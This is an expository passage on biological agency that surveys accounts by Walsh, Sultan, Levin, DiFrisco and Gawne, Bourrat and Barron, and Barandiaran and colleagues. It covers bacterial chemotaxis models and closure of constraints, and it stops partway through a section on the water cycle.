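The philosopher Denis Walsh defends the thesis that organisms are agents in his 2015 book *Organisms, Agency, and Evolution*, calling his position Situated Darwinism. *Forces, friction and fractionation*, a review of the book, finds it intuitive that organisms are goal-directed and robustly achieve their goals, and recommends Walsh's view as a corrective for anyone who thinks biology is only about genes. According to *Agency as an Inherent Property of Living Organisms*, scholars since the 17th century have credited the activity of organisms to either a divine engineer or the mechanics of their parts, rather than to the organisms themselves.

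Sultan, Moczek and Walsh (2021), in *Bridging the explanatory gaps*, turned this outlook into a proposal for research. They define biological agency as a living system's capacity to contribute to how it develops, persists and functions by adjusting its parts and behaviour to the conditions it meets. They define a goal as "a state that a system reliably tends to attain or maintain" through adaptive responses in a range of conditions. Neither definition requires intention or consciousness.

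Some biologists argue that research centred on genes struggles to explain how organisms come to have their traits, what they inherit, and where new traits come from. Plants with identical genes can grow broad, thin leaves in shade and small, thick ones in full sun, so nobody can predict a leaf's size and shape from the genes without knowing how the plant responds to light. This capacity to develop or behave differently in different conditions is called plasticity. Besides inheriting genes, offspring depend on surroundings and microbes that earlier generations have influenced. *Plasticity, symbionts and niche construction interact in shaping dung beetle development* (Rohner, Jones and Moczek, 2024) describes organisms that respond to their environment and actively modify it, including the living things in it.

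The argument about new traits starts from the four textbook processes of evolution. Selection, genetic drift and migration can only change how common existing variants are, so mutation has to supply everything new. Rohner and colleagues suggest that plasticity can also help new variants emerge, which selection can then favour or remove. Behaviour may have a similar effect. If some animals try an unfamiliar plant for non-genetic reasons, the new diet changes which of their inherited traits are useful. Evolutionary biologists already accept this process, called behavioural drive, so Quanta Magazine concludes that it is too late to exclude agency from evolution. But the process only requires behaviour to vary for non-genetic reasons, and many people would accept that it does without calling the animals agents.

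The biologist Michael Levin extends agency to cells and tissues, which he says have agendas of their own. In a 2020 essay, he and Dennett wrote that agents need not be conscious or understand anything, but must be structured so that they can use information to perform tasks, starting with self-preservation. This is a very general requirement on an agent's internal structure. Levin later defined agency instead as the degree to which the best way to predict, control or communicate with a system requires a model of its goals and preferences, which is close to Dennett's test of usefulness. Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, complain that it isn't always clear whether Levin means that cells have goals or that they act as if they did.

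Watson (2023) offers a more specific account of how a whole can be more of an agent than its parts. A competence can belong to the system, and not merely to its parts or its designer, if the system acquired it through experience, by changes in how its parts are organised. A thermostat doesn't meet this condition, because whoever wired it fixed that organisation in advance, but a network of cells that rearranged its connections as it learned could.

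### A concept without a research programme

DiFrisco and Gawne reject the whole approach. Their target is the claim that organisms have a capacity for goal-directed self-determination that neither mechanisms nor natural selection can explain. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The goal-directedness of organisms is either adaptation, which natural selection explains, or the pursuit of goals that an animal represents in its mind, which perhaps very few species can do.
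2. Without natural selection or reports from the organism, nobody can tell which goal it has.
3. Biologists who study mechanisms can already explain how organisms respond to context and how wholes affect their parts.
4. Nobody can test whether a whole organism, as distinct from some part or property of it, caused an event.
5. Biological agency therefore either renames something familiar or brings in psychology where it doesn't belong, and in both cases it yields no new predictions.

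Human beings can invent goals that have nothing to do with reproduction, such as winning at chess. The insects on the car bonnet also do something that doesn't help them reproduce, but they look for egg-laying sites on shiny surfaces only because selection favoured the habit when such surfaces were usually water. What selection favours may also differ from what looks good for an animal, so it isn't enough to define goals by "adaptive" responses, as Sultan and colleagues do. Male antechinuses, small marsupials, mate so frantically in the breeding season that they suffer anaemia and internal bleeding and die soon afterwards. Males that experimenters keep from mating live longer, so a biologist has to count offspring to decide whether the frenzy is adaptive.

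The second premise applies the problem of the rock that wants to roll downhill to living things. Animals reach death from many starting points and despite many disturbances, but nobody thinks death is their goal. A stem cell may mature into a specialised cell, or it may fail to and die. If the only evidence for its goal is what it ends up doing, we would have to count either outcome as its goal.

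DiFrisco and Gawne use the nerve cell to show that mechanisms can run from whole to part. Proteins in its membrane affect the cell's voltage by controlling the flow of charged particles, and the voltage in turn affects whether those proteins open. Researchers study this feedback by changing one variable and measuring another, and they would gain nothing by calling the voltage an agent. What looks like choice can have a similar explanation. The bacterium *E. coli* switches on a group of genes for digesting lactose when lactose is present and glucose is scarce. One could describe this as the bacterium deciding to change its diet, or as the sugars determining which of two stable states it settles in. Some nonliving chemical mixtures also switch between stable patterns.

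The fourth premise is based on what an experimenter can do. She can heat a yeast cell, change its acidity or remove a protein, but she can't disturb the whole cell without disturbing its parts. Biologists also often find that one part of an animal is responsible for something the whole animal seems to do. For example, a small population of neurons largely controls a mammal's daily rhythm.

DiFrisco and Gawne also suggest that the idea is attractive because people readily see agency and purpose even where there is none. Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed in 1944 that people who watch a film of moving triangles and a circle readily describe the shapes as chasing or helping one another. In a 2020 experiment by Roberts and colleagues, participants judged whether statements about purposes were true. Some statements were reasonable, such as that schools exist to help people learn. Others were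 unreasonable, such as that the Earth has an ozone layer to protect itself from ultraviolet light. Participants had to answer within 3.2 seconds in one condition and had no time limit in the other. With no time limit, people who believed in supernatural agents accepted more of the unreasonable statements than others did. Nonreligious participants showed the larger difference between hurried and unhurried answers, which suggests that they were also inclined to accept such explanations but could suppress that inclination on reflection. DiFrisco and Gawne accept that this doesn't show that organisms aren't agents, but it is a reason not to rely on the impression that they are.

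### Replies

The science writer Philip Ball defends a more modest idea of agency in *A response to 'Biological agency'*. He concedes that some proponents have offered agency as a rival to explanations by mechanism or selection. He sides with others who regard it as a real phenomenon that mechanisms and selection produce, and he thinks the critique misunderstands their concept. A critic could equally ask what the word "photosynthesis" adds to a description of molecules absorbing light and splitting water. Natural selection gave animals eyes, but we still need optics and neuroscience to understand sight. Ball thinks selection gave animals goals as well, and that how they pursue those goals is a further question. Adaptation may explain why foxes chase hares, but it doesn't predict whether a particular fox will chase a particular hare, since staying with her cubs is also adaptive.

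According to a survey for the John Templeton Foundation (2023), the absence of purpose in molecules doesn't prove its absence in organisms. Atoms have no consciousness or emotions either, but few people conclude that organisms only seem to have them.

Phages, the viruses that infect bacteria, can't swim and drift until they bump into a bacterium. Ball treats a phage as pursuing its bacterium much as a fox pursues a hare, only with simpler feedback between sensing and movement. This example works against him, because seeing a chase in this drifting is the mistake that DiFrisco and Gawne warn about.

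Ball is right that having a mechanism doesn't make a thing unreal. The comparison with photosynthesis, however, shows that agency still hasn't been tied to a particular process that can be checked for, as a botanist can check whether a leaf or a root photosynthesizes. Fulda's *Naturalizing Biological Agency* requires any scientific account of agency to locate agency among causes and to show that some explanation cannot do without it. Ball's reply partly meets the first requirement. On the second, he says only that a true theory of agency might one day explain how animals set immediate goals and resolve conflicts between them.

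Sultan responds in Quanta Magazine that there is nothing "spooky" in her proposal, which concerns the physical outcomes of natural processes, and that the widespread existence of agency is a testable hypothesis. Okasha doubts that this hypothesis is new, saying that agency is very often "no more than a fancy synonym for phenotypic or behavioral plasticity". Why Evolution Is True's *The intellectual vacuity of attributing “agency” and “purpose” to organisms* (2024) makes the same complaint about Sultan and colleagues' paper much more harshly.

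### Moving the entity

Bourrat and Barron offer a modest test for whether something is a candidate for having goals, not whether it really has them. The test is to imagine moving the entity elsewhere in its normal environment and consider whether it could still maintain itself and, where this applies, reproduce. If it survives only when returned to a particular position in a larger system, any goals probably belong to that system.

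Their most instructive case is the retrotransposon, a stretch of DNA that can be copied into new places in the genome. "Autonomous" retrotransposons carry the genes for the copying enzymes, while others rely on enzymes from the autonomous ones. The table gives the verdicts.

| Entity | After the move | Candidate for having goals? |
|---|---|---|
| Gene | the cell doesn't copy it unless it is back in a suitable position | no |
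| Chromosome | the cell can copy it inside the nucleus but not outside | only relative to the nucleus |
| Autonomous retrotransposon | it can still copy itself in the cell | yes |
| Other retrotransposon | it spreads only if the autonomous kind is present | only in that environment |
| Cell | many kinds survive, and some divide, but long motor neurons don't | often |
| Tissue or organ | it usually dies unless surgeons connect it to a blood supply | rarely |
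| Animal, plant or fungus | it usually survives and can reproduce | yes |
| Insect colony | it carries on, as honey bees do when beekeepers move a hive | often |

If an entity passes the test, whatever it needs for its upkeep must be either within it or available almost anywhere around it. An autonomous retrotransposon passes because it contains the instructions for its own copying machinery. The test doesn't show how an entity's parts work together to keep it going, which theories of organisational closure try to describe.

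Whether something passes the test depends on the choice of environment, as Bourrat and Barron acknowledge. They argue that organoids, miniature organs that researchers grow from stem cells, don't pass even though they survive outside any body, because an organoid put down at random in the laboratory, away from its dish and nutrients, would die. But someone who took the dish as the environment could conclude the opposite. Bourrat and Barron compare this to a familiar problem with probability, where a man's chance of living to eighty depends on whether one groups him with other smokers or with other mountaineers, and they know of no general solution.

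Whether a worker ant is a candidate agent or only part of one depends on whether her normal environment is the field or the nest. Alone in a field she would probably soon die, but in any part of her own nest she would carry on as before, though she might never reproduce. Bourrat and Barron also limit their test to living systems. Without that limit, a forest fire would be a candidate too, because it would keep burning and spreading if someone could move it to another dry part of the forest.

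### When it helps to talk about goals

Whether something is a candidate for having goals is a separate question from whether goals help explain it. Bourrat and Barron contrast algorithmic explanations, which describe a mechanism step by step, with teleonomic ones, which use a goal or function as shorthand. A full algorithmic explanation of the heart would require a book on fluid dynamics and muscle chemistry. The teleonomic explanation, "the heart is for pumping blood", is often enough, even though the heart fails the relocation test. Biologists also predict evolution by imagining that genes try to copy themselves, though genes fail the test too. Conversely, a bacterium passes the test, but a biologist can describe how it regulates its genes without mentioning goals.

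Goal explanations are a shorthand that leaves out detail, which makes them useful but can also make them misleading. Biologists once thought that worker bees existed to serve their queen, and so overlooked a more complicated arrangement in which the workers collectively control her. In the 1960s, critics objected that claims about animals behaving for the good of their species left out how selection acts on individuals. In both cases, people assigned a goal and stopped looking for the mechanism. But a supposed goal can also start an investigation, because biologists can work out what else a structure should do if it really serves that purpose. Bourrat and Barron recommend using goal explanations in this way, but they reject the idea that some explanations can only be stated in terms of goals.

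### What would count against it

The biological concept of agent remains loose partly because the word has two uses, and neither requires much detail about mechanisms. Biologists who want it to distinguish living things from everything else need a concept that covers bacteria and oak trees, so they relax its requirements until those qualify, and by then many organs and machines qualify too. Biologists who want to predict behaviour need only a goal that gives the right predictions. How strict the concept is also depends on where researchers start. Stankozi, in *A Hermeneutical Back-and-Forth Between Different Approaches to Agency*, observes that researchers who begin with human beings tend to set very strict requirements, while those who begin with life in general attribute agency very liberally.

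Few on either side say what would prove them wrong. If an agent is a living system that helps to maintain itself by responding to its conditions, then probably every living organism qualifies, and none could serve as a counterexample. People can protect the heuristic from refutation in another way. Suppose a biologist predicts that a bird will lay five eggs, and she lays four. He may conclude that she isn't maximising her fitness, or that he left something out of f, such as the harm a fifth chick would do to her next brood. The second conclusion may well be correct, and he can check it by following her into the next season. But if he adjusts f after every failure and never checks, no clutch size could count against the claim that she is a maximiser.

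Some versions of the claim that something is an agent could turn out to be false. An animal that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A isn't a rational agent in the economists' sense, and the relocation test excludes genes and most organs once the environment is specified. Henry Potter, who works on agency with the neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell, suggests in Quanta Magazine that researchers develop ways to measure its different dimensions. Such measurements could count against the thesis that organisms really are agents if it were possible for a healthy organism to score no higher than a thermostat.

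## Three conditions: individuality, being a source of activity, and norms

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, object that most definitions of agents leave words like "sense", "act" and "goal" unexplained. If we define an agent as a system that senses its surroundings, acts on them and pursues goals, we can't tell whether a robot vacuum cleaner is an agent until we know whether a signal from its bumper counts as sensing, whether turning round counts as acting, and whether a clean floor is its goal. Barandiaran and his colleagues add that a definition of agency shouldn't presuppose a notion of action, because action needs explaining just as much.

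In "Defining Agency" (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde start from a description of an agent that they expect nobody to dispute: a system that does something by itself, in some environment, according to a goal or norm. They derive three conditions from it. Individuality means that the system itself produces the distinction between it and its surroundings. Interactional asymmetry means that the system, and not only its environment, modulates how the two interact. Normativity means that the system can succeed or fail by a standard of its own. They then look for a kind of organisation that would produce all three, because they think behaviour alone is weak evidence for any of them.

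### Borrowed boundaries

An office worker may think of her desk, lamp, pen and computer as one system, her workplace, but only her use of them makes them a unit. Screws and gears hold a clock together, but what belongs to it "as a clock" still depends on somebody's interest in telling the time. Barandiaran and colleagues think people usually call robots agents for equally weak reasons, namely that the parts move around together and an observer finds the result useful.

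The philosopher Hans Jonas wrote in 1968 that people give an artefact its identity, whereas the identity of a living thing is "owned by, not loaned to its subject". Barandiaran and colleagues turn this into a regress argument. If something is an individual only because an observer marks it off from its surroundings, the observer must already be an individual. If the observer's individuality depends on a second observer, the second needs a third, and so on. The regress ends only with something that marks itself off, as a living cell does by making the membrane and enzymes that hold it together.

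The argument shows that some individuals must define themselves if observers are to draw any boundaries at all, but not that every agent must. A person can draw the boundary around a robot, and if that person is a self-defining individual, the regress ends after one step. Excluding the robot also requires Jonas's claim that an agent's identity can't come from an observer, and that claim needs its own defence.

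### The gliding bird and the diver

A system can seem to be the source of its activity even when it supplies little of the energy. Gliding to a perch seems to be something a bird does, although the wind does nearly all the work of carrying it and the bird steers with slight movements of its wings. This counts against one answer to what makes a system the source of its activity, which is that it supplies the energy. That answer does distinguish a cell that pumps ions out through its membrane, which does work, from a cell that bursts because water floods in, which does not.

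Another answer is to measure statistically whether changes inside the system regularly precede changes in how it interacts with its environment. Barandiaran and colleagues compare someone who dives off a cliff with someone who falls off it. Gravity and air resistance govern both descents in the same way, except for a split second at the start. The statistics would probably miss the difference without a large sample of nearly identical dives and falls.

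They therefore settle for something weaker than causing or powering the movement, which they call modulation:

dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S), where p belongs to Q

S is the state of the agent and E the state of the environment. In the first two equations, changes in each depend on both, so the relation is symmetrical. Q is the set of conditions that determine how they affect each other, such as whether the diver's feet are on the rock. The third equation breaks the symmetry because the agent's own state changes p, one or more of those conditions, during some limited period T. When the diver's leg muscles contract, S changes, her feet leave the rock, and F and G then describe free fall. She needn't control anything on the way down. In the middle of a field, the same contraction would only have made her hop, because the rest of Q would have been different. For the bird,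 p includes the angle of its wings.

Barandiaran and colleagues admit that the modeller often chooses what to treat as a condition and what to treat as a variable. Take a room whose temperature E follows

dE/dt = h − k(E − E₀)

where h is the heating, E₀ the temperature outdoors and k the rate at which heat leaks out. If h is a condition that the thermostat changes, the thermostat modulates its coupling with the room. If h is part of the thermostat's state, the two are merely coupled. The device is the same either way, and Barandiaran and colleagues say they would like a more principled way to draw the distinction.

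### The tremor and the kitten

The tremor of a person with Parkinson's disease comes from her own body and uses her own energy, but she isn't doing it. Barandiaran and colleagues say the tremor lacks a norm. Someone reaching for a cup can miss, but a tremor has no goal that it could fail to achieve. Planets can't fail to follow the laws of nature either. Barandiaran and colleagues say that a system regulates its interactions when it modulates them to satisfy a norm. At this basic level, they use "norm" and "goal" interchangeably.

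A system can also satisfy its own norm without doing anything. A kitten will die if its temperature drops too far, so when its mother draws it close on a cold night, the warmth meets a standard set by the kitten's own body, but the mother is the one who acts. Similarly, an operation can meet a standard set by the patient's body, though the surgeon is the one who acts.

Barandiaran and colleagues give these verdicts:

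| Interaction | Individual? | Source of the interaction? | Meets a norm of its own? | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | no | no | no | no |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | yes | no | yes, if it benefits the cell | no |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | yes | yes | no | no |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | yes | no | yes | no |
| Bacterium whose metabolism affects where it swims | yes | yes | yes | yes |

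Whether a creature counts as an agent depends on the interaction. The kitten is an agent when it crawls towards its mother, and the patient is one when she picks up a cup.

### The definition

Barandiaran and colleagues' final definition describes an organisation that would meet all three conditions. A system S is an agent for a particular coupling C with an environment E if and only if:

1. S is autonomous, in the sense that it produces and maintains itself:
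   - it is a network of processes, each of which depends on at least one other and enables at least one other, and would run down in isolation;
   - its environment consists of the outside processes that can affect it and that it affects;
   - it needs certain conditions, which its own organisation specifies and which depend on the environment.
2. S modulates C adaptively. It alters the constraints on the coupling, and the alteration helps to maintain some of the processes that make up S.

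In a bacterium, enzymes build the membrane and the membrane keeps the enzymes together, so both belong to the same network of processes. The sugar in the surrounding water doesn't, because the bacterium depends on it but it doesn't depend on the bacterium. The network therefore sets the bacterium's boundary. It also sets the norms, since some changes would make the network fall apart. Interactional asymmetry, the condition that an agent be a source of activity, comes from the second clause of the definition. Later theorists replaced the network of processes with a closure of constraints.

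The processes could be chemical reactions, patterns of activity in a brain, or social habits, so an agent needn't be alive. But it must have something at stake, and Barandiaran and colleagues conclude that a system which only optimises a function imposed from outside is not a model of agency.

### How a bacterium climbs a gradient

*E. coli* runs and tumbles by rotating its flagella, the long filaments on its surface. Anticlockwise rotation drives it forward in a run, and clockwise rotation makes it tumble.

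When receptors in the bacterium's membrane bind an attractant, they weaken an internal signal that triggers tumbling. Over the next few seconds, enzymes chemically modify the receptors until the signal returns to its usual strength. These modifications lag behind changes in concentration, so they act as a short memory of the recent level. If the receptors bind more attractant than the modifications have compensated for, the concentration must be rising, and the bacterium keeps running. Because the receptors keep readjusting, this method works at both low and high concentrations.

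Suppose a bacterium moves along a line at 20 micrometres a second, and its runs last an average of two seconds up the gradient and one second down it. A tumble is equally likely to leave it facing either way, so on average it makes as many runs up as down. It gains an average of 40 micrometres on each run up and loses 20 on each run down, so it climbs about 20 micrometres every three seconds, ignoring the time it spends tumbling.

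In 1969 the biochemist Julius Adler reported that this behaviour, called chemotaxis, doesn't depend on the bacterium's metabolism, the reactions by which it gets energy and rebuilds itself. *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis* (Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo, 2010) lists his evidence. *E. coli* swam towards some chemicals it couldn't metabolise and ignored some that it metabolised extensively. Some mutants were no longer attracted to a chemical but could still metabolise it. Chemicals with similar structures competed as attractants, as one would expect if they bound to the same receptors. On this view, metabolism builds the receptors and motors but doesn't affect which way the cell swims from moment to moment.

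Other bacteria behave differently. *Azospirillum brasilense* isn't attracted to chemicals that resemble its foods but that it can't use. If researchers block its metabolism of one food, it stops swimming towards that food but not towards others. *E. coli*, the species Adler studied, may be a mixed case. He found that glycerol, which *E. coli* metabolises, doesn't attract it, but later researchers saw it swim towards glycerol at similar concentrations. Its movement towards oxygen also depends on metabolism.

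### A cell with no sensors

Egbert and colleagues built a computer model to find out how much a metabolism could do without receptors. In each simulated cell, a catalyst turns a material and a source of energy into more of itself. The catalyst also decays, so it disappears if supplies run out. The more catalyst a cell contains, the more likely it is to tumble. A starving cell therefore wanders, while a well-fed one tumbles so often that it stays in place.

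The researchers placed 100 of these cells in a square arena and varied what it contained:

- With one source of food, the cells gathered around it.
- When enough of another food was available everywhere, they largely ignored the source.
- With food in two corners, the cells gathered in both. After the researchers added a chemical that blocked the use of one food, the cells left that corner only.
- They moved away from a poison, though they had no means of detecting it except its effect on their metabolism.
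- When a food was useless without an ingredient found only on the far side of the arena, it attracted only cells that had already picked up the ingredient.
- With two nutrients and a poison spread unevenly, the cells gathered where the combination kept their metabolism going, not where either nutrient was most plentiful.

Egbert and colleagues offer this model as a proof of concept, not a description of real bacteria, though they note that fumarate, a product of real metabolism, acts directly on the flagellar motor and makes tumbling more likely. The model also doesn't show how a cell becomes an individual, because the program simply puts a membrane around the reactions. In *Bacterial Chemotaxis*, Egbert (2013) used another model and found situations in which responding only to the environment or only to metabolism fails to prolong survival. A simple switch between the two behaviours was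 enough to combine them effectively.

### Chasing a chemical it cannot use

Suppose that *E. coli* swims up a gradient of a chemical that resembles food but that it can't digest. It is succeeding if the standard is climbing the gradient, since the concentration at its receptors is rising, but it is failing by the standard of its metabolism, because it could have been feeding somewhere else. An evolutionary biologist might say that the receptors exist because they led the cell's ancestors to food, and that the chemical has fooled the cell, as a shiny car bonnet fools an egg-laying insect.

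Barandiaran and colleagues have to choose the metabolic standard, since they derive norms from what a system needs now and not from its ancestry. By that standard, the bacterium is trying to feed and failing, which is a sensible answer. But their definition has trouble accommodating it, because it counts a modulation as adaptive only if it helps to maintain the system, and chasing the useless chemical does not. If a modulation must help on every occasion, the bacterium isn't acting at all when it fails, and there can be no failed actions. If it need only help usually, the definition has to specify whether "usually" refers to this cell's life, its present surroundings or the history of its species. A cell that spends its whole life in a dish with the useless chemical never benefits from chasing it.

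Barandiaran and colleagues also require the agent as a whole to do the modulating. They treat a subsystem that follows a fixed norm, whatever state the agent is in, as an external constraint on the agent. The receptors and motors that Adler described come close to being such a subsystem, which is presumably why the bacterium in the table is one whose metabolism affects its swimming. So whether a bacterium is an agent when it swims towards food could depend on a detail of its biochemistry that nobody would notice by watching it under ordinary conditions. This makes the term "agent" much more informative about internal organisation than it was under the sense-and-act definition, but it also means that the field's favourite example of a minimal agent may not qualify.

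### Sweating, and the candle again

Barandiaran and colleagues claim that the three conditions are jointly sufficient because they find it very hard to imagine a system that meets all three and isn't an agent. A sweating man may be a counterexample. His body maintains itself, and sweating changes how heat passes from his skin to the air and keeps his temperature within the limits he needs to survive. Yet his sweating isn't normally an action. Barandiaran and colleagues could accept it as minimal agency, and they do treat a cell's ion pumps as a simple example of a system regulating its interactions. Or they could say that only a subsystem is at work, but then they would have to say the same of the receptors that steer *E. coli*.

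Read literally, the definition seems to include a candle flame. The melting of the wax and the burning of its vapour keep each other going, and neither would last long alone. Rising hot gas also draws in fresh air, so the flame alters its own oxygen supply in a way that keeps it burning. Elsewhere, however, Barandiaran and colleagues say that an agent compensates for deviations from its norm. This would exclude the flame, because a weakening flame draws in less air when it needs more. "Adaptive" in the second clause should probably mean this kind of compensation, not just a helpful effect.

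### Where the norm comes from

The definition doesn't mention agents, actions or goals, so it avoids the circularity its authors criticised. It also explains how particular norms could arise. A biologist can study how a cell works and discover that it needs sugar and must avoid a certain acid, without asking what a designer wanted.

It is less clear that the definition explains why these are norms at all. To get from "this cell will fall apart unless it feeds" to "this cell ought to feed", we have to assume that lasting counts as success. Jonas simply asserted that it does, writing that for metabolism "'To be' is its intrinsic goal", and Barandiaran and colleagues quote him with approval. Their best reason is that a cell, unlike a stone, lasts only because of what it keeps doing. This difference in organisation is real, but one could accept it and still deny that the cell ought to do anything.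 The account therefore takes for granted a general norm, that the system should continue, and derives specific norms from it. Barandiaran and colleagues leave open how a system could be sensitive to norms that arise from the way all its processes depend on one another.

The problem grows when one body contains several self-maintaining organisations. Barandiaran and colleagues say a habit can be one, since habits can persist through being practised. A smoker's habit might then set a norm that she satisfies by lighting a cigarette, even though smoking harms her lungs. The definition gives no way to decide whether the habit's norm or her body's norm is her own.

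The psychologist Marek McGann (2014), in *Situated Agency*, accepts most of Barandiaran and colleagues' account but denies that norms lie wholly inside the agent. Whether a tailor has cut cloth well depends on the fabric, the customs of her trade and what people will want to wear next season. Barandiaran and colleagues had already argued that it is still the individual who takes on such norms and succeeds or fails by them. That may be true of the tailor, but it would still mean that one couldn't discover her standard of success by examining only how she is organised.

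### Action without self-maintenance

Tyler Burge separates action from self-maintenance. He presented his account of "primitive agency" in *Primitive agency and natural norms* (2009) and in a book the following year. According to Pollon's *Agency in the Natural World* (2019), Burge begins with examples such as swimming, eating, mating and parenting, and proposes that all of them are coordinated behaviour by the whole organism that issues from its "central behavioral capacities". Like Barandiaran and colleagues, he thinks single-celled organisms can act without representing anything. Fulda also denies that agency requires cognition, and places bacteria between automata and thinkers.

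Burge holds that a paramecium, a single-celled organism, acts when it turns its mouth towards food and eats, but not when proteins pass through its membrane, even though it needs them to. Shivering helps keep a mammal alive, but Burge counts it as passive because it doesn't normally come from central capacities. He would count a male antechinus that mates until it dies as acting, since mating is one of his standard examples of action. Barandiaran and colleagues could include the fatal mating only if they found some self-maintaining process that it sustains, such as a pattern of behaviour.

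Burge's account fits ordinary judgements about shivering and mating better, but it depends on what "central" means. He says that central processes in larger animals are roughly those the central nervous system controls, and that something analogous holds for simpler organisms. Pollon points out that the brain also controls shivering, coughing and sneezing. In a paramecium, the nucleus helps regulate almost everything, including digestion, while the membrane and the cell's internal skeleton control swimming more directly. No single part controls all of Burge's examples of action without also controlling some of his examples of passive behaviour. Burge's defenders could reply that science will eventually discover what the examples have in common, but Pollon says this would make the account trivial, because no finding could count against it.

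Both accounts require the whole organism to be involved, but Burge looks for central capacities that coordinate the rest, whereas Barandiaran and colleagues insist that no central controller does the regulating. Pollon avoids the dispute by defining basic agency as moving to the best overall place, given several competing needs. He argues that single-celled algae and water fleas do this. The simulated cells that settled between two nutrients and a poison seem to do it too, though they have no controller or sensors.

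## Closure: systems that maintain the conditions of their own existence

Barandiaran and colleagues define an autonomous system as a network of processes that depend on and enable one another, but the melting and burning in a candle flame seem to form such a network too. Other theorists have tried to specify more exactly the kind of mutual dependence that an organism has and a flame lacks. They usually trace the idea to Immanuel Kant, who wrote in 1790 that an organism is both cause and effect of itself. One wheel of a watch moves another but doesn't make it, whereas a tree grows its own leaves and the leaves keep the tree alive. Kant struggled to reconcile the apparent purpose in organisms with mechanical explanation. According to *With Kant, Beyond Kant*, recent theorists avoid the conflict by treating purpose as a natural result of how organisms are organised.

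### Autopoiesis and efficient causes

In the 1970s the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced the term autopoiesis, or self-production, for the organisation of a living system. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that produce components, which in turn continually regenerate the network and make the system a distinct unit in space. A bacterium's enzymes and membrane belong to such a network and maintain each other.

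The American theoretical biologist Robert Rosen added a distinction between two kinds of cause in *Life Itself* (1991). When the enzyme lactase breaks lactose down into simpler sugars, the lactose is the material cause of those sugars, because it turns into them. The lactase is their efficient cause, because it brings about the change. Rosen wrote this as f: A → B, where A is the lactose, B the simpler sugars and f the lactase. He held that a material system is an organism if and only if it is closed to efficient causation, meaning it produces all its own efficient causes. On this view, a bacterium can take in lactose but has to make its own lactase.

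Montévil and Mossio (2015) argue in *Biological organisation as closure of constraints* that both ideas need more detail. Maturana and Varela didn't specify which components have to depend on one another, so it is hard to tell autopoiesis from the many other circular chains of change in nature. Rosen didn't explain how a biologist could pick out the efficient causes in a real organism. Montévil and Mossio combine Rosen's distinction with the biologist Stuart Kauffman's suggestion that some of the work in an organism goes into building the structures that direct that work. In a steam engine, by contrast, the cylinder makes the expanding steam push the piston, but the steam doesn't build the cylinder.

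In *Genealogies of organizational closure*, Rubin, Roli and colleagues (2026) list more than half a dozen concepts of closure from different fields and complain that people often confuse closure with feedback. A thermostat has feedback but not closure, because neither the heating nor the room's temperature made its metal strip or could replace it.

### When a set of constraints is closed

Montévil and Mossio start from the idea of a constraint, a structure that channels a process while remaining unchanged by it. Suppose that A turns into B. Then C is a constraint on this process at a timescale τ if and only if:

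1. over that time, what happens to B depends on whether C acts on the process;
2. over that time, the process doesn't alter the features of C that make this difference.

Blood vessels are a constraint on the movement of oxygen. They bring it close to every cell, whereas without them it could reach cells only by diffusion. They keep their shape while blood circulates, though the body rebuilds them over longer periods. An enzyme is a constraint on the reaction it speeds up. It changes briefly when it binds to a molecule, recovers by the end of the reaction and eventually breaks down. So whether something is a constraint depends on the process and the timescale.

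The heart looks like an exception, because it seems to give its own energy to the blood. Montévil and Mossio reply that the energy comes from chemicals that the beat uses up in the heart's muscle cells. The constraint is the heart's structure, which directs this energy and is practically unchanged by the beat.

Constraints wear out, and other constraints may help to repair or replace them. A constraint C₁ at timescale τ₁ depends on C₂ if C₂, at timescale τ₂, constrains a process that produces the features C₁ needs for its role. For example, an enzyme depends on ribosomes, the structures that assemble proteins. The dependence is direct if C₂ constrains the last step in producing at least one of those features. In cells like ours, newly assembled proteins still have to mature, so an enzyme's shape depends only indirectly on the ribosomes.

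A set of constraints is closed if:

1. each constraint in the set depends directly on at least one other in the set;
2. at least one other constraint in the set depends on it, directly or indirectly;
3. nobody could split the set into two sets that are each closed.

### A cell with three constraints

A very simple hypothetical cell has a membrane, an enzyme and a transporter. The transporter is a protein that lets raw material in through the membrane. The enzyme sits on the membrane's inner surface, where it turns the raw material into fatty molecules and adds them to the membrane. The membrane holds both proteins in place.

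| Constraint | What it channels | Timescale | What maintains it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membrane | proteins and raw material that would otherwise drift away | 1 second | the enzyme directly, the transporter indirectly |
| Enzyme | the conversion of raw material into membrane | 0.01 seconds | the membrane directly |
| Transporter | the entry of raw material | 0.001 seconds | the membrane directly |

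All three constraints meet the conditions. Each depends directly on another and helps to maintain another, though the transporter's help is indirect because the enzyme still has to convert what the transporter brings in. The set also can't be split into two closed sets, because one of them would contain a single constraint with no other to depend on.

The membrane counts as a constraint even though its molecules come and go, because it keeps its shape during the second or so it takes a loose protein to drift away. If it consists of a million fatty molecules and loses 100 a second while the enzyme adds 100, it replaces only one molecule in ten thousand in that time.

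Montévil and Mossio call a dependence slow if the maintaining constraint works on a longer timescale than the one it maintains, and fast if it works on a shorter one. The enzyme's dependence on the membrane is slow, while the membrane's dependence on the enzyme is fast. They argue that a closed set needs both kinds. In a simple ring of constraints with different timescales, this is because a chain in which each constraint depends on a slower one could never return to its starting point.

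Suppose the cell is in a broth of ready-made fatty molecules, which slot into the membrane by themselves and replace every molecule it loses. The membrane no longer depends on the enzyme or the transporter, so it fails the first condition. The enzyme and the transporter still depend on the membrane but no longer maintain anything, so they fail the second. The cell no longer has closure, although it might last just as long and look the same from outside.

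If the raw material could instead seep through the membrane unaided, the closed set would only shrink: the cell wouldn't need its transporter, but the membrane and the enzyme would still maintain each other. Montévil and Mossio therefore attribute closure only to the largest set of mutually dependent constraints in the available description. The heart and lungs depend on each other, but only the whole body is closed. A description of a real cell would also have to include the ribosomes and everything else that makes new proteins.

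### The water cycle, the flame and the bacterium

In the water cycle, clouds turn into rain, rain into rivers, rivers into sea and sea into clouds. Montévil and Mossio say this is a cycle of processes without closure, because none of these things acts as a constraint on the others. The constraints, such as the shape of the ground, come from outside. A river that carves the bed directing its flow doesn't achieve closure either, because the bed is a single constraint and closure requires each constraint to depend on another.

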